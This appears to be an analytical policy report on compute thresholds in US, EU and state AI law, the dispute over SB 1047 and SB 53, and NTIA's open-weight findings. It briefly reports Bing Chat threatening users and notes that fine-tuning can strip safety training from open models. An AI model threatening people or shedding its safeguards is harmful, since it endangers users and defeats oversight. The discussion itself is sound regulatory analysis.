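President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Legislators in California and other states have reused its training-compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP |
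| Legal effect | A duty to report to the government | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
| Duties | Report training plans, protection of the model's weights, and results of red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| Who updates it | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commission |

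Neither law blocked a model merely because it had crossed the threshold. The US order required companies to share the results of any red-teaming, but did not require them to do it. Heim and Koessler think the reporting duty still pushed companies to test, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider can rebut this presumption by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria such as the number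 of users and the quality of the training data.

The Commission has to argue that a model below the EU threshold belongs in the stricter category. Above the threshold, the burden of proof moves to the developer, who has to argue that the model does not belong there. This is a mild form of what the Wingspread participants wanted, because a developer that fails to make its case has to test and protect the model but may still sell it.

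The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A high FLOP count alone does not trigger these penalties.

### Where the numbers came from

The EU AI Act's preamble explains why the law uses compute. Recital 111 calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and notes that people may understand a model's full abilities only once it is on the market. Recital 112 adds that developers plan training carefully and allocate compute in advance, so they can know early whether a model will cross the threshold.

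These are good reasons for measuring compute, but they don't explain why the threshold is $10^{25}$ rather than, say, $3\times10^{24}$. The drafters called it an "initial threshold" and cited no harm or test result that first appeared at that level. Hooker found no justification for either number in any of the policies that used them. She reports that the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said the US figures had huge "signaling power", and she thinks these figures probably influenced the European debate.

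Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator should choose $10^{25}$ if she thinks models like GPT-4 already deserve oversight, and $10^{26}$ if she thinks no existing model is worrying but the next generation might be. These thresholds fit the models of the time. By July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed $10^{25}$, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. No developer had officially reported a model above $10^{26}$.

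Both numbers therefore seem to reflect where the frontier was when officials wrote the rules, which is at best expert judgement about danger. Hooker calls the thresholds precautionary policy because they applied to few or no models in use and rested on the belief that larger ones would bring new risks. Neither government stated what probability of harm it would accept. That omission is forgivable when duties are as light as the US ones, because the cost of restriction in the break-even formula is small and even a very low probability of serious harm would justify requiring a report.

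The biological threshold had weaker support. Hooker notes that one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without appearing much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The model would then fall under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in general but are unsure whether one makes sense for biology. Data quality matters more there, and specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories could have to report.

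### Hooker's objection

When she wrote the essay, Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI company. She concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* repeated her case for policymakers. Cohere has an interest in how governments regulate models, but her argument isn't obviously self-serving, because it implies that smaller models need more scrutiny.

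She argues first that training compute is a poor guide to how capable a model is. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs all raise performance with little or no extra training compute. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms the older model BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

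These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on parameter counts, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 176 billion parameters on about 680 billion tokens. Some small models do well because their developers trained them for much longer, and a compute threshold would include that extra training. Hooker's point about better methods still holds, but the parameter counts exaggerate it.

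Her second argument is that regulators cannot forecast dangerous abilities from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. A lower error does not show when a model will become able to help with a cyberattack, and many specific abilities improve irregularly. A regulator would need that forecast to place a threshold where danger begins.

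Equally capable models can also pose different risks. If two developers use the same amount of training compute but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, a compute threshold treats the two models alike.

### Heim and Koessler's defence

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept much of this. They say compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it as a first filter because it is cheap to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. A compute threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford the largest training runs.

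A crude measure like training compute is tolerable if it triggers only scrutiny. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use compute to decide which models to examine, and use the results of those examinations to decide which safeguards to require. They would let compute alone trigger some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, provided that developers can drop them if the model proves harmless. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment.

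Other specialists largely agree on that limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not directly decide high-stakes questions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. They disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. This gives Heim and Koessler some support, though fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and the researchers warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

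Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds deals better with harmless models that are selected than with dangerous models that are missed. Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, of which ten are dangerous, and a threshold selects 40 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. If the selected models are tested, the developers of the 32 harmless ones pay for some unnecessary tests; if they are banned, the public loses those 32 models. This is a strong reason to prefer scrutiny to restriction. But in both cases two dangerous models go unexamined, and Hooker's objection is largely about such misses. The EU partly addresses them by letting the Commission classify models that fall below the threshold. The US order relied on the Secretary of Commerce to revise its technical conditions.

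### More models above the threshold

Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier is soon far below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed $10^{26}$. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the EU threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

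The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, but if 165 models are above the threshold, most of them are not at the frontier. Their developers can try to rebut the presumption, but each attempt takes up their time and the Commission's, so a threshold that covers this many models is no longer easy to administer.

### Dangerous models below it

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes $2.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Recital 111 also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but its list does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generates one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The total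 is still less than half the EU threshold.

The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that such a student model could still fall under the Act, because Article 51 also covers models that show high-impact capabilities in technical tests. This closes the gap in law, but someone must first suspect that the model has these capabilities and test it. The compute threshold was meant to show regulators which models to examine.

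Compute used when a model runs is a harder problem for training-compute thresholds. A model can work through a problem at length, or produce many answers and pick the best. Hooker cites an estimate that some such techniques improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, half the EU threshold, would perform like one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP.

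Heim and Koessler knew of this estimate and suggested that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They expected those improvements to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is less confident. It concedes that a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual running compute might waste most of it, but describes a case where performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. It concludes that inference scaling "threatens to break" the whole approach.

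Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not solve the problem. Generating a billion tokens with the 405-billion-parameter model takes about $8\times10^{20}$ FLOP, which would raise the total by only 0.002%, even if those tokens let a user solve a problem that the model had failed on before. A lower threshold for heavily used models would depend on what each customer does with the model, which the developer cannot know before training.

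*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both of these routes around the threshold, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Hooker was right that a fixed number would quickly become outdated. Heim and Koessler also expected this and urged regulators to keep updating the threshold. Their two-stage design still makes sense only if regulators have another way to find dangerous models that used little compute.

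### What could replace compute

A capability threshold would catch a model distilled from another model, and also a model that reasons for longer before answering, provided testers give it the time. But a developer needs to know which models to test, so Heim and Koessler want capability thresholds as a second stage, after compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise argues that compute thresholds persist mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

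Under a developer-based threshold, any company whose annual revenue or spending on AI research exceeded a stated sum would have to assess and report on the risks of its models, however much compute each one used. The company could not avoid these duties by distilling a model or by moving compute from training to use. Accountants already measure revenue and research spending, so a regulator would not have to decide how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model.

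A financial threshold could miss dangerous models made by small companies. A start-up could fine-tune an open-weight model on pathogen data for very little money and stay below any plausible threshold. A laboratory can also train a frontier model before it has much revenue. Research spending is a more direct measure, but a group of companies could divide it among subsidiaries unless the law counted them together. The approach is most attractive if the largest developers create most of the risk, because it would then put the duties on organisations able to carry them out. Heim and Koessler also consider this an advantage of compute thresholds.

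Hooker proposes combining several measures into a risk index and scrutinising the models that score in the top 5–10% each year. The threshold would then adjust automatically, much as the EU's poverty-risk threshold moves with median income. Of the 165 models in the forecast, this would select 8 to 17, a number a regulator could handle.

But poverty depends partly on how a person's income compares with other people's, while the danger of a pathogen involves no such comparison. Under a percentile rule, regulators would examine a tenth of models whether all or none of them could help someone make a pathogen. A developer would also not know whether its model was in the top tenth until its competitors had released theirs. The index seems better suited to choosing which models a regulator should examine first than to deciding which developers have legal duties.

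Heim and Koessler suggest simpler combinations, such as compute with capability tests to catch the most powerful models, or compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used. How a law combines measures matters as much as which ones it chooses. A rule covering developers that exceed either a compute threshold or a spending threshold will miss fewer dangerous models, while one that requires both will spare more small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers decide what a threshold should achieve before choosing one, and that they provide for replacing the metric as well as the number.

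### The Commission's review

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative process. Heim and Koessler explain why it is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, but there is reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be fairly safe or if too many small firms cross it.

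France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision. The Commission was due to tell member states on 18 September 2025 about its plans to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

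That choice of priorities is questionable, because only the other criteria would catch a distilled model. Raising the threshold tenfold, to $10^{26}$, would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2028 by only about half, from 165 to 81, according to the 2025 forecast. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. It does not appear to have adopted a new threshold before its enforcement powers took effect that August.

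## California's frontier AI bills and the dispute over how much evidence a law needs

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that went beyond requiring reports on models above the US compute threshold. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed a successor that mostly requires developers to disclose information. Between the veto and the new law, researchers argued about how much evidence a law needs before it restricts a technology.

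### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than \$100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations and cost more than \$10 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that $10^{26}$ operations cost \$70 million. At that price, \$100 million would buy about $1.4\times10^{26}$ operations, so the cost test was the stricter one. If computing prices halved, \$100 million would buy twice as many. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a dangerous model whose training cost fell below the dollar thresholds.

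The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which covered four kinds of event that a model caused or materially enabled:

1. Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for.
3. Harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
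4. Other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill left "mass casualties" undefined. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so its definition of harm already included a test of marginal risk.

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially within the company.

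The developer made the judgement itself and needed nobody's approval, so this was not licensing. The state attorney general could sue if he thought the developer had judged wrongly. He could seek penalties before anyone was harmed if the violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million.

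SB 1047 gave no probability at which a risk became unreasonable. American courts have long handled similar questions in negligence cases. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is due when its burden is smaller than the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity. This is the break-even calculation for a precaution that removes the whole risk. A court applying the bill would not have known the probability of harm, which regulators don't know either. It could instead have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, which the bill made relevant. That comparison would have shown whether a company was less careful than its peers, but not whether the whole industry was careless.

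The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded. The developer had to build this ability before training, state in its protocol when it would use it, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify when a shutdown was necessary. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. The smallest cluster covered by this rule could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations a second, enough to reach $10^{26}$ in under twelve days.

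### The arguments over the bill

Wiener presented the bill as modest, calling it a "commonsense measure" that would put into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Nathan Calvin, counsel for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a California State Senate press release that the veto was a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the duty had to apply to development, because limits on use cannot be enforced once people have an unsafe system.

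The opponents' main complaint was a lack of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of this argument. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and also raised concerns about American competitiveness. After the veto, the venture capitalist Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understood the marginal risks of AI. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, calling estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

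Lofgren was right about observed harm. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that supported the bill's approach, conceded that no AI system had yet helped an amateur design a bioweapon or carried out a catastrophic cyberattack. But no catastrophe causes observable harm before it happens, and the bill was meant to prevent one from happening. Casado's demand is more reasonable, because researchers can measure marginal risk in advance with a controlled trial. The bill's exclusion for public information partly met his demand.

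### Newsom's veto

Newsom's own objections, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), were different. He objected first that the bill selected models by cost and computation. Smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, he wrote, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

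The first complaint is a reason to cover more models, and the second is a reason to cover fewer. A law based directly on risk could satisfy both, but it would need a reliable way to measure each model's risk, which no public body had in 2024. The first complaint is also a strange reason to have no law, because a rule that misses some dangerous models still helps with the ones it covers, unless it gives people a false sense of security that leaves them worse off.

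Newsom asked for less evidence than the members of Congress did. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. But he objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Taken literally, this is a forecast based on measured abilities, which researchers can make before anyone is hurt. Yet in the same message he praised federal guidance against "demonstrable risks", and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed within 30 days. He never explained what a trajectory analysis would have to show for him to accept a ban on releasing a model, so legislators could not tell what would change his mind.

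### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors made the best-known academic case for tying AI policy to evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily. They wanted research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of threat, and a blueprint matching possible conditions in society, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses.

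As Transformer noted, that blueprint closely resembles the if-then commitments that AI companies had begun to make. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on building biological weapons, a company might be allowed to deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. Until a model has that ability, the company only has to write a plan and keep testing, so people who doubt that the danger will ever arrive lose little by accepting the rule.

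Companies could voluntarily write and enforce their own commitments, governments could write the rules, or the law could require companies to write rules and follow them. SB 1047 took the last approach, which Transformer preferred because companies under competitive pressure break voluntary promises and governments knew too little to set the details. Transformer also argued against waiting for a model to cross a tripwire before starting to legislate, because a law might take another two years.

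The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". In a passage that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes, it says that measures taken early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and could even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. This description makes it sound as if governments can only choose how long to wait for evidence and cannot affect how quickly it arrives.

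Casper and colleagues reply that the law partly determines how much evidence there is. If companies have no duty to report, much of what they know stays private. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause, to the dismay of many researchers. Other gaps exist because some problems are hard to measure. For example, developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases in its associations persist and are harder to detect.

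A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and its successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights are also weak evidence of safety. If each flight had an independent 25% chance of disaster, there would still be a 7.5% chance ($0.75^9$) of nine safe flights in a row. A few years of frontier models without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the next model is safe, particularly if it can do things that earlier ones could not.

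Casper and colleagues' most pointed argument is about industry money in AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and most computer science faculty in one survey had at some time taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco, where a doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. In October 2024 its authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

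It is fair to criticize the missing disclosures, but they do not show that the argument was wrong. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, which a company trying to hide its risks would be unlikely to request. The more useful criticism is that the group's article gave regulators no particular role in these measures. The group called for more evidence without specifying who would have to provide it.

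Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does for food companies. Poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules improve that understanding. They list fifteen process measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

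We can use the break-even example from the start of the report to estimate the rough value of such information. A restriction costs 1, the harm would cost 100, and the restriction halves the risk. Suppose the regulator thinks the probability of harm is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%.

| | If the probability is 0.1% | If it is 10% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict at once | −0.95 | 4 | About 1.5 |
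| Learn the answer, then decide | 0 (no restriction) | 4 | 2 |

Learning the answer is worth about 0.5 to her, so a reporting rule that revealed it for less than half the cost of a restriction would be worth having. If political opposition would otherwise keep her from restricting at all, the information is worth the full 2, provided it persuades the opponents. Real reports are less conclusive, so they are worth less. If she has no power to impose a restriction, no matter what she learns, the information has no value in this calculation.

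This supports Casper and colleagues on cheap measures such as registration, where the main harm from a badly drawn threshold is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. Independent assessments are more expensive and might delay a release, but Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments. They also address the fear that disclosure will lead to heavier rules later. If it does, they say, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and a democracy should not protect itself from information. That seems right, though it will not reassure a company that expects lawmakers to overreact.

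### The California Report

Newsom had commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in the month of the veto from the academics Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. It appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill, but its view of evidence differed considerably from that in Lofgren's letter. It argued that evidence-based policy also includes prediction and scientific reasoning, because nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. The example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because physicists could make that prediction from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a larger AI model will do.

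The historical cases are more persuasive. By the 1970s, researchers had warned about weak security on computer networks. In 1988, a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day. The underlying weaknesses remained after he was prosecuted because everybody had already built on the early design. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Britain's Stern Review later estimated that reducing emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year, compared with at least 5% for doing nothing.

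These warnings all proved right, and such cases are easy to find in hindsight. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point to laws that aimed at the wrong problem or were too burdensome. In 1992 the United States regulated home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. They also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Together, the two sets of cases support acting early in ways that are easy to reverse, but they don't show which set AI belongs to.

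The California Report supplied some of the analysis that Newsom had said was missing from SB 1047. It found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Because this evidence came from capability tests, much of it from the developers, the report recommended that companies publish more, that outsiders check what they publish, and that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.

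On thresholds, it compared four things that a law could measure.

| What the law measures | Example | The report's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable, since small companies can build influential models and large companies in other industries may only be experimenting |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Unsuitable on its own, and best as a first filter if used at all |
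| The model itself | Results of risk evaluations | Promising, but people disagree about which evaluations to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not know it, especially for open models |

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect at the start of 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
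|---|---|---|
| Models and developers covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and over \$100 million in training cost | Over $10^{26}$ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue above \$500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or in some cases \$500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
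| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | \$1 million per violation |

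The new definition of catastrophic risk is more precise than the old one because it replaces "mass casualties" with a number. It is also narrower in one respect, because the threshold applies to a single incident. If criminals used a model for 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no one fraud would come near the threshold.

More importantly, the two bills use the definition differently. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their models from causing the harm it defined. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, which capability thresholds it uses and how it reduces the risks it finds. The state can fine a developer for not following its own framework, so a promise there to hold back a model with a certain ability has some legal force. But the developer chooses what to promise,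 and may replace the promise if it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 thus leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have overruled the developer's judgment.

SB 53's coverage tests fit the California Report's advice poorly. The report warned against thresholds based on a company's general size, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. SB 53 follows the report in using training compute as a first filter, but then sorts developers by revenue. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its well-known R1 model, does not pass even the first filter. By the company's own figures, V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations counting only the active parameters, or $6\times10^{25}$ counting all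 of them. Newsom's complaint that the bill he vetoed could miss small but dangerous models applies almost as much to SB 53, which he signed.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also forbade developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The act is stricter than SB 53 on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

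Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which SB 1047 also included but SB 53 does not. The audits address a weakness of disclosure rules. The California Report's history of tobacco and oil companies is largely about firms whose public statements contradicted their own research. A duty to publish does little against that unless someone can compare the statements with the research, which auditors could do if they have enough access and independence. Several people who commented on the report's draft thought that outside AI evaluation was still immature and short of agreed standards, which may be a reason to start the audits late.

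The federal government has tried to limit such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. The California Report's tobacco example, in which a weak federal rule blocked stronger state ones, is a reason to look closely at what any federal law would put in their place.

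### Disclosure and the objection to precaution

Disclosure laws mostly avoid Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option, including regulation. Nobody has plausibly explained how filing an incident report could cause a catastrophe, so even strong precaution would not forbid a state from requiring one on weak evidence. This is probably why people with opposite instincts about technology support such laws. Winter and Bullock think that new technologies are usually beneficial and call the strong precautionary principle "simply bad policy", but like Casper and colleagues, they want governments to gather information now.

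But Winter and Bullock add the condition that governments spend heavily on expertise and have flexible legal powers ready, because building an institution takes years and a dangerous model may leave only months to respond. SB 53 gives California some of the information but not the powers. The state can fine a developer for a false or missing report, but SB 53 gives it no authority to stop a release that an honest report shows to be dangerous. As in the calculation above, the information is worth much less if nobody can act on it.

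Disclosure is still useful because people behave differently when others can read their records. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, since an opponent may later show the document to a jury, as happened to Ford in a well-known case. A legal duty to keep records makes it harder to leave dangers unrecorded, and a company that has to describe a danger has a reason to fix it first. This works best against harms that build up slowly or happen repeatedly, because customers, courts and legislators have time to respond. They may not have time in a pandemic, so somebody has to decide before release, on incomplete evidence, whether the risk is acceptable. Disclosure makes precaution much less burdensome, but it leaves that decision to the company that wants to release the model.

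## Open-weight models and the US decision to monitor rather than restrict

If a company's report shows that its model is dangerous, a government with the right powers can order the company to switch it off. Such an order doesn't work on an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the parameters can keep running their copies. In 2024 a US agency considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring the models instead.

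### Why waiting costs more with open weights

Mistral AI, a French company, published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A developer that does this cannot withdraw the model or see what people do with it. Users can also remove the safety training by fine-tuning, which takes far less money and skill than building a model. But open release also lets a hospital run the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and lets researchers study it without asking permission.

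For the regulator who was unsure whether the probability of harm was 0.1% or 10%, learning the true probability before deciding was worth 2, on a scale where the loss from a restriction is 1. If the weights are public by the time she learns the probability, a restriction removes none of the risk, so learning it gains her nothing. She could instead delay the release while she investigates. This is better than releasing at once if the loss from the delay is less than 2, and better than a permanent restriction if that loss is less than about 0.5.

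### What NTIA found

The executive order that set the US compute thresholds also required the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It drew on 332 public comments and compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models, and accepting or promoting openness.

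NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It reported that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. It found the evidence "not sufficient" to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, but did not claim that the models were safe. It added that a ban would make the evidence worse, since researchers mostly study models that are already public.

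Studies of released models are a poor guide to the next one. NTIA conceded that proof of danger might come only after developers had released a model with the dangerous ability. It proposed testing the best closed models, because open models tend to match them months or years later. The government would measure this interval, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", and use it to prepare.

For each possible harm, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of responses. In an example NTIA offered only as an illustration, the harm is someone building a weapon. The indicators are how much education that person needs when a model is helping, and where they can buy the materials. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting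 either the model or the materials. If it still took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. This approach allows for cases where the materials are easier to control than the model.

The report's scope left out some of the clearest harm. NTIA followed the executive order's definition and excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but people were already using much smaller open models to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

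### How much of the plan the government carried out

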